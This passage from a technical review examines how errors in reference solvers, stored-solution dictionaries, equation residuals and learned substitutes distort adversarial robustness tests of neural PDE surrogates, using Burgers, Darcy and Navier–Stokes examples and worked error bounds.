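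2. Exchanging R and T gives ‖F(x) − T(x)‖ ≤ ‖F(x) − R(x)‖ + ρ(x) ≤ M + ρ_max at every input, so W ≤ M + ρ_max.

No smaller bound holds in general. If the surrogate is exact (F = T), then W is zero and M equals ρ_max, so the test counts the solver's error as the surrogate's. If the surrogate reproduces the solver exactly (F = R), then M is zero and W equals ρ_max, so the test detects none of the surrogate's error.

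The same steps give a slightly sharper result. M can exceed W by at most the reference error at the input with the largest measured error, while W can exceed M by at most the reference error at the input with the largest true error. If the attack finds the first of these inputs, a tester can estimate the reference error there, but nobody knows where the second input is. It is therefore easier to check that M is not too high than that it is not too low.

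The reference error at the original input appears in neither statement. In the two-input example, the true solution is 10δ₁ − δ₂, the surrogate is 0.1 + 10δ₁ + δ₂, and the worst-case error is 2.1. Suppose the tester now uses a coarser solver that reacts too weakly to δ₁:

R = 7δ₁ − δ₂

This reference is exact at the original input, where δ₁ = δ₂ = 0. But the measured error is |0.1 + 3δ₁ + 2δ₂|, which reaches 3.71 near (0.83, 0.55), where the true error is only 1.21. Using this reference therefore makes the result too high and causes the attack to miss the worst input. The identity for the worst-case error becomes 2.10 = 3.71 + 0.89 − 2.50, where 0.89 is the search gap and 2.50 is the reference error at the point found.

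### Attacks that find the solver's errors

A solver-referenced attack maximises the difference between the surrogate's output and the solver's. This difference grows when either output moves away from the true solution. As the surrogate becomes more accurate, the attack increasingly finds inputs where the solver's own error is largest.

Numerical errors in a reference solution can be rare and very large. On the SPICE sample, Kuryla and colleagues compared forces from the strictest integration grid with forces from the default grid. The typical difference was 30.1 meV/Å, but without one outlying structure it was 1.34 meV/Å. A test on a few dozen random structures would probably miss that outlier. If a similar structure lay within an attack's budget and the tester used the default grid, moving towards it could raise the measured error far more than any fault in a good surrogate. Koehler and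 Thuerey suggest deliberately searching for the inputs at which a surrogate is most accurate relative to the solver it was trained on. They liken this to the search for adversarial examples, but it would in effect target the solver.

An attack can also make inputs harder for the solver to handle accurately. A budget in the Euclidean norm limits the size of a perturbation but not how fine its detail is, and grid error rises steeply as detail gets finer. For example, the upwind scheme, a simple method for moving a pattern across a grid, shrinks waves whose height should stay the same. With the settings in Patel (2026), in *The Symbol of the Surrogate*, a wave 64 grid cells long loses about 0.1% of its height in one step, while a wave four cells long loses 29%. A solver can therefore be very accurate on smooth test inputs but inaccurate on the same inputs after an attack adds ripples a few cells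 wide.

Even slight roughness in the starting state can make a reference solution less accurate. For Burgers' equation with a smooth starting state, von Bargen and colleagues reached an estimated error of about 2 parts in 100 billion with 2,044 Fourier modes, the waves that make up the computed solution. For the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how a mixture separates, the starting state has a kink where the two ends of the periodic domain meet. They used 16 times as many modes (32,704), and the estimated error was still over a hundred times larger.

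In the Navier–Stokes example from Sun, the rise from 34.82 to 263.9 may well be mostly surrogate error. A finer solve at the attacked field would help to show how much of the 263.9 comes from solver error.

### When the surrogate shares the solver's error

Testers often score a surrogate against the solver that produced its training data. Patel tested whether surrogates trained on solver output learn the equation or the solver's approximation of it. The main test is linear advection, in which a pattern moves at a constant speed without changing shape. Any pattern on a periodic grid is a sum of waves, and the exact solution shifts each wave without changing its height.

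Patel trained identical networks on data from two numerical schemes. The upwind scheme shifts each wave by the right amount but makes it too low, while the Crank–Nicolson scheme keeps the height but shifts the wave too little. Patel then gave each network one small wave at a time and recorded the wave's height and position after one step. The table gives averages over the finer half of the waves that the grid can represent. Each entry lists the fraction of the height that remains, then the lag behind the exact position in radians (a full wavelength is about 6.28).

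| Training data | The data's own values | Convolutional network | Fourier neural operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upwind scheme | 0.395, 0 | 0.395, 0.003 | 0.395, 0.004 |
| Crank–Nicolson scheme | 1.000, 0.824 | 1.000, 0.824 | 1.000, 0.825 |
| Exact solution | 1, 0 | 0.987, 0.025 | 0.999, 0.001 |

The networks reproduced the errors of their training schemes almost perfectly. The bottom row shows that the Fourier neural operator can learn the exact motion when the data contain it. On upwind data its mean squared error was only about 3 × 10⁻⁸, but fine waves lost about 60% of their height at every step. An attack that uses the upwind scheme as its reference would find almost none of this error.

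Patel summarises the comparison in a provenance coefficient, α. A complex number, G, describes the effect of one step on a wave. Its size gives the change in height and its angle gives the shift. The coefficient is the component of the network's error, G_network − G_exact, in the direction of the scheme's error, G_scheme − G_exact, divided by the size of the scheme's error. It is 1 if the network inherits all of the scheme's error and 0 if it inherits none. Networks trained on either scheme had an α of 1.00.

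Using only one scheme would have left the cause uncertain. Neural networks tend to damp fine waves whatever their training data, and this damping resembles the upwind error but not the Crank–Nicolson lag. A network that reproduces the lag must therefore have learned it from the data. The difference between the two trained networks was at least 99.9% of the value expected if both fully imitated their training data.

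The effect also appeared for Burgers' equation, where the surrogates' outputs were 5 and 27 times closer to their training solvers than to a more accurate solver. The evidence comes from one-dimensional problems, two network types and three training runs per case. Removing the inherited error does not by itself make a surrogate accurate. After further training on 25 exact samples, α fell to about 0 for the convolutional network, but the error against the exact solution stayed at the limit set by the network's design.

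Shared error can also reverse the conclusion in the two-input example. A surrogate trained on the coarser solver might learn 0.1 + 7δ₁ − δ₂. Its error against that solver is 0.1 at every point in the budget, so it looks almost perfectly robust. Its error against the true solution reaches 3.1, compared with 2.1 for the original surrogate.

### When the surrogate is better than its training solver

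A surrogate can also be more accurate than the solver it learned from, and scoring it against that solver then makes it look worse than it is. Koehler and Thuerey call this emulator superiority. They measure both the surrogate and its training solver against a more accurate solver and divide the surrogate's error by the training solver's. A ratio below 1 means the surrogate is more accurate than its training solver.

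*From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*, Felix Köhler's 2026 dissertation, gives an example, simple enough to work out by hand, of how a surrogate can be more accurate than the solver it learned from. The example is diffusion, which should shrink every wave by a known factor at each step. The surrogate has a fixed formula with one adjustable number, which it learns from an inaccurate solver using waves of a single length. It matches the solver exactly at that length. At other lengths, the formula determines the answer and happens to be closer to the truth than the solver is. With Köhler's settings, the training waves are about 6.7 grid cells long. For a wave four cells long, the exact factor is 0.540, the solver gives 0.667 and the surrogate gives 0.585, so the surrogate's error is about 0.36 times the solver's.

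Larger networks showed the effect too. Koehler and Thuerey trained a network on the first, smooth states from the Burgers solver they had stopped early. Shocks appear only later, and for a number of steps the network moved them more accurately than the solver did. In a test that uses this solver as the reference, part of the network's reported error would actually be improvement over the solver.

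These findings are compatible with Patel's. Patel trained on waves of all lengths and tested single steps, where a flexible network would be expected to copy the solver. Koehler and Thuerey found no superiority on the first step when the training and test inputs came from the same distribution, but they did find it over several steps or on inputs unlike the training data. Attacked inputs may or may not resemble the training data, so a tester can't tell in advance whether scoring against the training solver will overstate or understate the surrogate's accuracy.

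The remedy is to score the surrogate against a finer or different solver, though the search can still use the training solver. Köhler points out that published datasets often make this difficult. Usually one solver supplies the training data, the reference and the baseline for speed comparisons, and fixed benchmarks such as PDEBench don't let users change that solver. A tester who has only the stored solutions can't tell whether a surrogate is accurate or merely reproduces the solver's errors.

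### Estimating the reference error at the attacked input

A tester can estimate the grid error at an attacked input by solving again on a finer grid. The method assumes that the error shrinks as a known power of the grid spacing h:

R_h − T ≈ A hᵖ

Here R_h is the solution with spacing h, p is the order of the method, and A doesn't depend on h. For a second-order method, p = 2 and halving the spacing divides the error by four. Subtracting the same formula for spacing h/2 removes the unknown T:

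R_h − R_{h/2} ≈ A hᵖ (1 − 2⁻ᵖ)

Richardson extrapolation therefore estimates the error of the coarse solution as 2ᵖ/(2ᵖ − 1) times the difference between the two solutions, and the error of the fine solution as 1/(2ᵖ − 1) times that difference.

Suppose a tester attacks a surrogate and measures an error of 0.050 against a second-order solver. The tester solves again at the attacked input with half the grid spacing, and the two solutions differ by 0.012. The error in the coarser reference solution is then about 0.012 × 4/3 = 0.016. By the triangle inequality, the surrogate's true error at that input lies between about 0.034 and 0.066.

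The fine solution is also a better reference, with an error of about 0.012/3 = 0.004. If the surrogate's error against it is 0.045, the true error lies between about 0.041 and 0.049. The extra solve thus reduces the width of the interval from 0.032 to 0.008.

A third solve, with a quarter of the original spacing, checks the assumed order. When the spacing halves each time, the observed order is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between successive differences (Bect, Zio and colleagues, 2021, *On the quantification of discretization uncertainty*). If the second difference is 0.003, the ratio is 4 and the order is 2, as assumed. If the second difference is 0.006, the order is only 1, the coarse reference error is 0.024 instead of 0.016, and the interval based on the coarse reference widens to between 0.026 and 0.074.

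Engineers usually add a safety margin through the grid convergence index, which multiplies the estimated error of the fine solution by a safety factor. According to Bect and colleagues, the recommended factor is 1.25 when the order is known and the tester has checked that the error follows it, and 3 otherwise. In the example, these factors give a margin of 0.005 or 0.012 around the fine solution. Bect and colleagues stress that the resulting range is not a statistical confidence interval. *Mixing of miscible liquids* (2026) reports a numerical uncertainty of 2.39% for the power drawn by a simulated stirred tank. A surrogate error of 2% against a reference like that would mean little, because it is smaller than the reference's own uncertainty.

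Interpolation and the time step matter more for attacked inputs than for ordinary ones. An attack usually returns values only at grid points, but a finer solver also needs values between them. The tester has to use the same interpolation rule at every resolution, or the problem will differ slightly from grid to grid. The time step usually has to shrink with the grid spacing. Lockard (2010) notes that refining a three-dimensional simulation in space and time multiplies the work by the fourth power of the refinement ratio, so halving the spacing and the time step takes 16 times the work. That would be impractical at every step of an attack, but the tester needs the finer solution only for the inputs reported at the end.

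### When the estimate fails

Phillips and Roy (2014) emphasise that Richardson extrapolation works only in the asymptotic range, where the grid is fine enough for the error to follow the power law. *Grid-converged Solution and Analysis of the Unsteady Viscous Flow* (2017) found that, for a two-dimensional flow with shocks in a tube, a grid of 3,000 by 1,500 cells was in this range but one of 2,000 by 1,000 was not. Whether a grid is fine enough also depends on the input, so a check at the original input doesn't establish that the grid is fine enough for the attacked one.

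Solutions at three levels of refinement can show whether the results are converging. *Evaluating Uncertainties in CFD Simulations of Patient-Specific Aorta Models* (2023) classifies convergence by dividing the latest change between successive solutions by the previous change. If the ratio is between 0 and 1, the solutions converge steadily, and the extrapolation applies only in this case. A negative ratio means that the solutions oscillate, so two of them may agree by chance. A ratio above 1 means that they are moving apart. In *Surface-access limitation in catalytic porous monoliths* (2026), a study of flow through a porous catalyst, the last refinement changed the result more than the previous one did when the flow rate was ten times the base value. The study therefore treats its estimate for that case as qualitative. Using the norm of the difference between whole fields can hide oscillation,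 because a norm is never negative, so some individual values are worth checking too.

Discontinuities often lower a solver's order of convergence. In Darcy flow through a material with two possible values, the slope of the solution jumps wherever the material changes, and every point that an attack flips adds boundaries and corners. A solver that is second-order for smooth materials may converge more slowly, in which case the factor of 4/3 would underestimate the error. The tester should measure the order from three grids with the same material map. Sharp edges in the geometry cause similar problems. For the wing section, Diskin and colleagues found that resolution near features such as the sharp trailing edge was the major factor.

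In a chaotic system, the error estimate from comparing coarse and fine solutions fails once the forecast is long enough. The two solutions drift apart until they differ about as much as two unrelated states, and further refinement only delays this. At the growth rate Dai and colleagues measured for turbulence, making the initial error ten times smaller delays the divergence by about 2.6 turnover times. For long forecasts, *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?* (2026) describes studies that compare long-run statistics or the rates at which nearby states separate.

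Refinement also doesn't detect errors that all the grids share, such as those from a poor turbulence model. A loose iterative tolerance adds an error that does not shrink with the spacing and can spoil the estimate, so the tester should tighten the tolerance first. In DFT the corresponding check is to tighten the software settings. Kuryla and colleagues varied the settings one at a time and compared two independent programs on the SPICE sample. With strict settings in both, the forces differed by 1.52 meV/Å. A check that takes less computation is to sum the forces on all atoms, which should give zero for an isolated molecule. A large sum reveals an error, but a small one doesn't rule it out, because errors on different atoms can cancel.

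### Judging a surrogate against the reference's own violations

Some tests check whether a surrogate obeys a physical law instead of comparing it with a solution. They can't replace a reference solution, but they also need an allowance for numerical error. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to set this allowance. Metamorphic testing is used when the correct output is unknown, and checks relations that should hold between a program's outputs or within one output. For example, mirroring a symmetric flow problem should mirror the prediction. The team accepts such a test only if its tolerance is larger than the error of the calculation that measures the violation.

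Their main case is a surrogate for incompressible flow past a cylinder, where the divergence of the velocity, which measures the net flow out of each small region, should be zero. But when the team calculated it on the mesh, even the reference solution had a noticeable divergence. The reference would have failed a strict test, so they postponed judging whether the surrogate conserves mass. Instead they checked that its divergence was no more than 1.5 times the reference's, and it passed in all 162 comparisons. This shows only that the surrogate is not much worse than the reference on this measure. The team did not establish whether the reference's divergence came from the measuring formula, the solver or the data, and a surrogate that reproduced divergence caused by the solver would also pass.

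In another example, the reference solution's conservation error was small enough to establish that the surrogates violated the conservation law. The team trained six Fourier neural operators as surrogates for Burgers' equation and the heat equation with periodic boundaries, where the total of the field should stay constant. The reference solver's total drifted slightly, and the team used that drift as the tolerance for each case. The surrogates exceeded it in all 24 cases.

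## Substitutes for a new reference solution

A search that uses a solver as its reference must run the solver at every step, which often takes too long, and some solvers cannot accept the perturbed input. Testers instead use the stored solution for a similar input, a check of how well the prediction satisfies the equations, or the output of another learned model. Each substitute has its own error, which can be much larger than the solver's.

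### The nearest stored solution

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness for Fourier Neural Operators*, Adesoji and Chen turned to stored solutions because of a mismatch in resolution. Their networks for Burgers' equation and Darcy flow read thinned fields, which keep one grid point in eight, but the solver needed the full grid. An attack on a thinned field therefore produced an input that the solver could not take. Their procedure for these two equations has five steps:

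1. Perturb the thinned input within the budget. The attack takes 10 gradient steps, each a tenth of the budget, and restarts 10 times.
2. Generate many new random fields on the full grid (5,000 for Burgers and 10,000 for Darcy) and thin them in the same way.
3. Find the thinned field with the smallest Euclidean distance to the perturbed input.
4. Retrain the network on the matched fields.
5. Run the solver on the full-resolution version of the match, and compare its answer with the network's output at the perturbed input.

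The comparison in the last step involves two different inputs, which may not be close. Adesoji and Chen remark that a perturbed Burgers field "can be very different from its closest surrogate", meaning the matched field. For Darcy flow, they add that 10,000 fields may be too few for a good visual match.

Their Navier–Stokes network took unthinned fields as input, so they ran the solver directly for that equation. As the budget grew, the mean squared error over 100 test inputs rose about 80% faster than the budget for Burgers and 50% faster for Darcy, but about 40% slower for Navier–Stokes. They suggest that the rise was slower either because the exact solver served as the reference or because the network was more robust, but their experiment can't show which. They also retrained the networks for Burgers and Darcy but not for Navier–Stokes, so the results don't support ranking the three equations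 by robustness.

Even the steep rise within one equation is hard to interpret. Suppose a surrogate is perfect and the attack pushes its input away from every stored field. The surrogate's output changes with the input while the stored answer stays fixed, so the gap between them can grow in proportion to the budget, and the squared gap quadratically. Adesoji and Chen describe the Darcy curve as seemingly quadratic, which is consistent with this effect but could also result from real surrogate error.

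### How wrong a neighbour's answer can be

Let x be the perturbed input and b the nearest stored input. The tester uses R(b) in place of the true solution T(x). By the triangle inequality,

‖R(b) − T(x)‖ ≤ ‖R(b) − T(b)‖ + ‖T(b) − T(x)‖ ≤ ρ(b) + L‖b − x‖.

Here ρ(b) is the solver's error at the stored input, and L is the largest factor by which the true solution magnifies a change in the input. The label error is therefore at most ρ(b) plus L times the distance to the stored input.

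In the two-input example, the solver's output is 10δ₁ − δ₂. A neighbour 0.2 away along δ₁ gives a label that is wrong by 2.0, almost as much as the surrogate's worst-case error of 2.1, while one 0.2 away along δ₂ gives a label that is wrong by only 0.2. The Euclidean search ranks the two neighbours equally because it uses only the distance between points, not how strongly the output depends on each input.

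The measured error also depends on the direction of the mismatch. At the worst input, (0, 1), the surrogate returns 1.1 and the correct answer is −1, so the true error is 2.1. If the nearest stored input is (0.2, 1), its label is 1 and the measured error is 0.1. If it is (−0.2, 1), the label is −3 and the measured error is 4.1.

Storing more fields shortens the distance to the nearest one slowly. If the inputs vary in d independent ways, halving the typical distance takes about 2ᵈ times as many fields. Going from 200 fields to 20,000 shortens it by about 37% with d = 10, and by about 14% with d = 30. Random test fields are usually smooth, so an attack can add a ripple finer than anything in the stored fields. If the ripple has size p, the nearest stored field is at least p away, however many are stored.

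The original input is always within the budget ε of the perturbed input. A stored neighbour gives a smaller bound on the label error than the original solution only if it is closer to the perturbed input. At Adesoji and Chen's smallest budget, 0.01 in the maximum norm, the original field was probably much closer than any of the new random ones. If the collection also includes the original inputs and their solutions, the nearest stored input is never further away than the original.

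### Larger dictionaries

Sun calls such a collection a dictionary and tested dictionaries of 200, 2,000 and 20,000 stored solutions. At each step, the attack looked up the stored input nearest to the current perturbed one and used its solution as the label. Sun then used the solver itself to score every input the attack found, so label errors could affect the search but not the reported result. In Adesoji and Chen's tests of Burgers and Darcy, label errors could affect both.

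The table gives mean squared errors for Burgers' equation over 50 inputs, in units of 10⁻⁴. They are the same kind of error as in the earlier comparison of search objectives, but divided by the 1,024 grid points.

| Search | Budget 0.125 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean error) | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Fixed label | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Dictionary of 200 | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.62 |
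| Dictionary of 2,000 | 1.05 | 1.21 | 1.65 |
| Dictionary of 20,000 | 1.06 | 1.24 | 1.80 |
| Solver, full gradient | 1.28 | 2.73 | 7.09 |

All three dictionaries did better than a fixed label. With the fixed label, the attack found inputs where the surrogate was on average slightly more accurate than at the original ones. Making the dictionary a hundred times larger raised the error found at the largest budget by only about 12%. The increase over the clean error was about 13% as large with the largest dictionary as with the full-gradient search, and about 10% as large with the smallest. For Darcy flow, dictionary size made no consistent difference. At 875 flips, the errors with 200, 2,000 and 20,000 stored solutions were 0.0347, 0.0309 and 0.0320, compared with 0.0874 for the full-gradient search.

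A denser dictionary improves the labels but still omits the same part of the gradient. The label stays constant until the nearest neighbour changes, so the search direction depends on how the surrogate's output changes with the input, but not on how the solver's output would change. The attack therefore can't distinguish input changes whose effects the surrogate predicts correctly from those it predicts incorrectly.

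Whether a dictionary saves time depends on the equation and on where the stored solutions come from. In Sun's tests, one attack step on a batch of 50 Burgers inputs took 0.0095 seconds with the largest dictionary and 0.63 seconds with the full gradient, about 66 times as long. For a batch of 20 Darcy inputs, the times were 0.044 and 0.078 seconds. The gap is smaller because Darcy flow is steady and needs no time-stepping. These timings exclude filling the dictionary. A dictionary of 20,000 solutions takes 20,000 solves, while a 100-step full-gradient attack on 50 inputs takes 5,000 solves and as many backward passes. The dictionary therefore saves time mainly when the solutions already exist, for example as training data, or when the tester will use them to test many models.

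### Equation residuals

A residual is what remains when the tester puts a prediction into the governing equation. In Sun's version of Darcy flow, the pressure u satisfies −∇·(a∇u) = 1 for material map a, so the residual of a prediction F is −∇·(a∇F) − 1. The tester can compute it from a few derivatives of the prediction, without solving the equation. Unlike a fixed label or a neighbour's answer, the exact residual passes the perfect-surrogate test, because the true solution has zero residual at every input.

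In *StablePDENet*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the residual to train surrogates on perturbed inputs. Their attack starts from a random perturbation and follows the signs of the gradient to increase a loss that combines the residual with violations of the boundary and initial conditions. They state that they use this loss in place of the true solution error to avoid recomputing a numerical solution for every perturbation. They also describe the maximum of this loss as the largest discrepancy between the prediction and the reference solution, but this is accurate only where a large residual accompanies a large error.

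For a linear problem, the link between the two is exact. Write the equation as Au = f, where A is the operator and f the source. The true solution satisfies AT = f, so the residual of a prediction is

r = AF − f = A(F − T), and therefore F − T = A⁻¹r.

The norms then satisfy

‖r‖ / ‖A‖ ≤ ‖F − T‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖ ‖r‖.

If the tester knows ‖A⁻¹‖, the right-hand inequality uses the residual to give an upper limit on the surrogate's error at that input without a solve. But an attack has to determine which of two inputs has the larger error, and the residual can rank them wrongly when the lower and upper limits on the error are far apart.

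The one-dimensional Poisson equation, −u″ = f with u = 0 at both ends of the interval from 0 to 1, shows how this happens. Suppose a prediction differs from the true solution by c sin(kπx), an error with k half-waves. Differentiating twice gives a residual of ck²π² sin(kπx), which is k²π² times the error. A broad error with k = 1 and height 1 has a residual of height 9.9, while a fine ripple with k = 40 and height 0.01 has a residual of height 158. An attack that maximises the residual would choose the input that produces the ripple, because its residual is 16 times larger, even though the broad error is 100 times larger than the ripple.

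In unstable systems, a prediction can have a tiny residual at all times and still have a very large error. For example, the equation u′ = u with u(0) = 0 has the solution u = 0. The prediction F = 0.001(eᵗ − 1) starts at the correct value, and its residual, F′ − F, is always 0.001, but by t = 10 its error is about 22.

Many surrogates don't output enough information to compute a residual. Sun could not use a residual for Burgers' equation or Navier–Stokes because the calculation requires the rate of change at the final time, and those surrogates don't output closely spaced states around that time. Subtracting the initial state from the final one and dividing by the elapsed time gives only the average rate over the whole run.

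For Darcy flow a single predicted field is enough. The residual search did worst in the comparison described earlier, but Sun also ran one that let the attack add more flips per step as the budget grew. In that comparison, the residual search did better than the fixed label at the three smaller budgets, but found only 0.022 at 100 flips and 0.026 at 875, while the full-gradient search found 0.048 and 0.087. In a separate test at 437 flips, the residual attack raised the mean squared error from a clean value of 0.63 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.93 × 10⁻⁷, while the full-gradient attack raised it to 7.4 × 10⁻⁷. The Poisson example suggests why the residual attack is weaker. Darcy's equation also contains second derivatives, and every flipped point creates new edges in the material, where a small local misfit can have a large residual.

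A step of the residual attack took about 45% less time than a full-gradient step, but this modest saving does little to make up for finding so much less of the error.

### When the reference solution has a residual of its own

In practice, testers compute the residual on a grid, often from a simplified form of the equations, so even the reference solution may have a residual well above zero. Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026) analysed this case in *NeuroForge* for surrogates that predict steady air flow around wing sections. Their reference solutions solve the averaged equations with a turbulence model. The residual, computed on a grid of 128 by 128 points, leaves out a term for how the turbulent viscosity varies in space.

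Jabbary and Ghanavati's residual-floor theorem starts by comparing the reference solution with a field in which air moves at the same velocity everywhere, as if there were no wing. All of this uniform field's derivatives are zero, so it satisfies the monitored equations exactly. It violates the condition that air is at rest on the wing's surface, but the monitored residual leaves that condition out. The reference solution has a non-zero residual, r\*, which they call the floor, so the uniform field is better than the reference by this measure.

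Near the reference, the residual of a prediction with error e is approximately r\* + De, where r\* is the reference's own residual and D is the derivative of the residual with respect to the field. An error can lower the size of the residual if De points against r\*. Some errors have De = 0 and leave the residual unchanged to first order. For example, suppose the field is a single number, with r\* = 0.5 and D = 2, so that the residual's size is |0.5 + 2e|. An error of −0.25 gives a residual of zero. An error of −0.5 gives 0.5, the same as the reference, while a smaller error of 0.3 gives 1.1. An attack that maximizes the residual would therefore select the input with error 0.3 over the one with error −0.5.

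Jabbary and Ghanavati also saw the residual and the error move in opposite directions. They repeatedly applied a correction network, trained with the reference solutions as targets, to one surrogate's predictions. After three rounds, the mean squared error in horizontal velocity had fallen from 3.92 to 2.29, while the residual had risen from 0.11 to 0.54. The result comes from a single trained model, but the theorem explains why it is possible.

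Classical error estimation weights a residual by the solution of an adjoint problem. A recent bound for physics-informed networks multiplies the residual by a stability constant, which corresponds to ‖A⁻¹‖ above. Both approaches require the residual to vanish at the exact solution, as Jabbary and Ghanavati point out, but a floor removes that guarantee.

The residual was still good at identifying poor predictions. Across 200 test cases, the rank correlation between a prediction's average residual and its error was 0.61 for the strongest network (1 would mean identical rankings). Discarding the 10% of cases with the largest residuals improved accuracy by about 67% as much as discarding the 10% with the largest errors. Computing the residual took about a millisecond per case, so a tester could use it to choose which of many inputs to compute a reference solution for.

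It is uncertain how well this ranking holds under adversarial attack, because Jabbary and Ghanavati measured it on inputs not chosen for their residual, whereas an optimiser searches for exceptions to it. For a weaker network, the correlation was 0.40 on ordinary test cases, 0.31 at angles of attack (the tilt of the wing to the oncoming air) outside the training range, and 0.75 at Reynolds numbers outside the training range.

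### A second learned model as the reference

Another learned model, G, can supply an answer and its derivative at any input almost instantly. The search objective becomes ‖F(x) − G(x)‖, where F is the surrogate, and this differs from the surrogate's true error by at most G's error at x. G's error is harder to estimate than a solver's, which can be estimated by refining the grid, because a network has no comparable setting.

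Agreement between the two models is weak evidence of accuracy if they were trained on the same data. Suppose a second network in the two-input example has the same error in its δ₂ term as the surrogate and returns 10δ₁ + δ₂. The surrogate returns 0.1 + 10δ₁ + δ₂, so the two differ by only 0.1 throughout the budget, although the surrogate's true error reaches 2.1.

Disagreement can also mislead, because an optimiser may find an input where G is the model that fails. Design optimisation offers evidence, since it also searches for inputs that a learned model rates highly. In *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion*, Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues (2026) designed laser pulses that compress a fuel pellet until it undergoes fusion. They trained a network to stand in for LILAC, a one-dimensional simulator that predicts 12 outcomes, such as the energy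 released. The network's average error on simulated data was 1.4%.

One method used by Luna Gutierrez and colleagues adjusts 12 numbers that describe the pulse until the network predicts the desired outcomes. They report that it often produced pulses unlike the training data, for which the network's predictions were unreliable. The network's average error of 1.4% is a poor guide to its error on these pulses, because that average describes ordinary inputs. They do not report LILAC results for these pulses, so the network's error on them is unknown.

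Their main method trains a second network to generate whole pulses, using the learned simulator to evaluate them. As a precaution, the generator first learns only to reproduce known pulses, because early in training its output would be too unlike the data for the learned simulator to evaluate. When the team searched for pulses with a higher energy yield, they also required each candidate to resemble a known pulse in its frequency content. In ordinary tests of the two best generators, the error in the outcomes was 1.93% and 1.65% according to the learned simulator, and 2.07% and 2.01% according to LILAC. The learned simulator therefore slightly underestimated the error both times.

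The search for higher yields was a harder test of the learned simulator. For each of 60 good pulses, the team generated 20 candidates and selected the one with the highest predicted yield, requiring a predicted gain of at least 10% with no extra laser energy. They then ran LILAC on the selected pulses. One generator's pulses gained 17.74% on average, although 14% of them did not exceed the 10% target. The other generator's pulses gained 2.79% on average. If those pulses had met the same selection rule, the learned simulator's predictions of their gain were too high by at least 7 percentage points on average. The team names bias in the learned simulator as a central limitation.

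### Searching with a substitute and scoring with the solver

In an adversarial test, the substitute can guide the search while the solver scores the inputs found. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues similarly did not use the learned simulator's predictions as their final result for yield. As with a fixed-label search, the score is a lower bound on the worst-case error after an allowance for the solver's own error, however poor the substitute is.

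The substitute may rank candidates wrongly, so it helps to run the solver on several of the best ones. Suppose the substitute gives errors of 5.0, 4.6 and 4.1 for three inputs, and the solver gives 2.2, 3.9 and 3.0. The result to report is 3.9. A tester who ran the solver only on the top candidate would report 2.2, and one who relied on the substitute alone would report 5.0.

In Sun's timings, a 100-step search for 50 Burgers inputs takes about 1 second with an existing dictionary, and scoring the results with the solver adds about 0.16 seconds. A full-gradient attack takes about 63 seconds. In that time, a tester could run and score more than 50 dictionary searches from different starting points. Sun didn't test whether that many restarts would find errors as large as those found by the full-gradient attack. They may not, because every search lacks the same part of the gradient.

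Solver runs during the search can also show when a substitute has stopped being useful. If the error measured against the substitute keeps rising over 20 steps while the error measured against the solver stays flat, the attack is probably exploiting the substitute, and the tester can stop that run. The tester can also add each new solution to the dictionary, which gives later steps a much closer neighbour than any random field would. Sun proposes a similar scheme for future work, in which coarse solvers, simplified models or learned gradients would select candidates and an accurate solver would check them periodically, but cautions that the bias in such gradients needs separate study.

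A low score from a two-stage test is weak evidence of robustness. For Burgers' equation at the largest budget, a tester using the search with 20,000 stored solutions would have reported an error of 1.80, when the worst-case error was at least 7.09 by the same solver. The original input also belongs among the candidates, because it lies within every budget. The fixed-label search returned 0.89 at the largest budget, below the clean error of 1.02.

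## Leaving the solver out of the gradient

A tester who runs the solver at every step of the search avoids the label errors of a stored or learned substitute. But many solvers don't return derivatives. Testers usually handle this with a stop-gradient attack, which recomputes the solver's answer at each step but treats it as a constant when differentiating. Every error the attack computes is correct, because the answer is always up to date. But the right search direction also depends on how the solver's answer changes with the input, which the attack ignores.

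### Two gradients for the same error

Let e = F(x) − R(x) be the difference between surrogate and solver at the current input x. The search objective is ½‖e‖². A small change h in the input changes the surrogate's output by J_F h and the solver's by J_R h, so the difference changes by (J_F − J_R)h. To first order, the objective changes by

e · (J_F − J_R)h = (J_Fᵀe − J_Rᵀe) · h.

The vector that multiplies h is the same gradient as before, now written as one term from the surrogate and one from the solver:

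full gradient = g_F − g_R, with g_F = J_Fᵀe and g_R = J_Rᵀe.

Treating the solver's answer as a constant amounts to setting J_R to zero, which leaves

stop-gradient direction = g_F.

Attacks with and without the solver's gradient compute the same error e at the same input, so an error of 5.0 found by a stop-gradient attack is as good a lower bound on the worst-case error as the same error found with the full gradient. The omission matters when the attack finds only small errors, because the incomplete gradient may have caused it to miss larger ones.

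At the original input, g_F equals the gradient of the fixed-label objective because R(x) = R(x₀). Later steps use the new value of e but still multiply it by J_Fᵀ alone. Each step therefore pushes the surrogate's output away from the solver's current answer as if that answer did not change with the input.

### When a step lowers the error

A short step αg_F changes the objective by

α g_F · (g_F − g_R) = α(‖g_F‖² − g_F · g_R).

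To first order, then, the error rises only if

‖g_F‖² > g_F · g_R.

The squared norm of the surrogate's term has to exceed its inner product with the solver's term. This always holds if the solver's term is the shorter of the two, or if they are at least 90 degrees apart. It fails if the solver's term points in a similar direction and is long enough. For an accurate surrogate the two terms are nearly equal, so a slight difference in strength decides whether the step raises the error or lowers it. (The condition applies inside the budget. At the edge, the projection also changes the step.)

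In the two-input example, the surrogate's gradient is (10, 1) and the solver's is (10, −1). There is only one output, so each term is its gradient multiplied by e. Each term's squared norm is 101e², and their inner product is 99e². The condition barely holds, and the stop-gradient direction is 84 degrees away from the full gradient. With a step size of 1, the first step from the original input goes to (1, 0.1), and the projection returns it to (0.995, 0.0995). Every later step returns to that point. The error there is 0.30, although the error at (0, 1) is 2.1. The fixed-label attack ended at the same point.

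Now suppose the solver reacts slightly more strongly to δ₁ than the surrogate does, and the clean error is 0.5:

F = 0.5 + 10δ₁ + δ₂

R = 10.5δ₁ − δ₂

The squared norm is still 101e², but the inner product is now 104e², so the condition fails. Each step raises the solver's output more than the surrogate's, which closes the gap between them. The attack again ends near (0.995, 0.0995), where the error is about 0.20, less than half the clean error. The worst error in the budget is 2.56.

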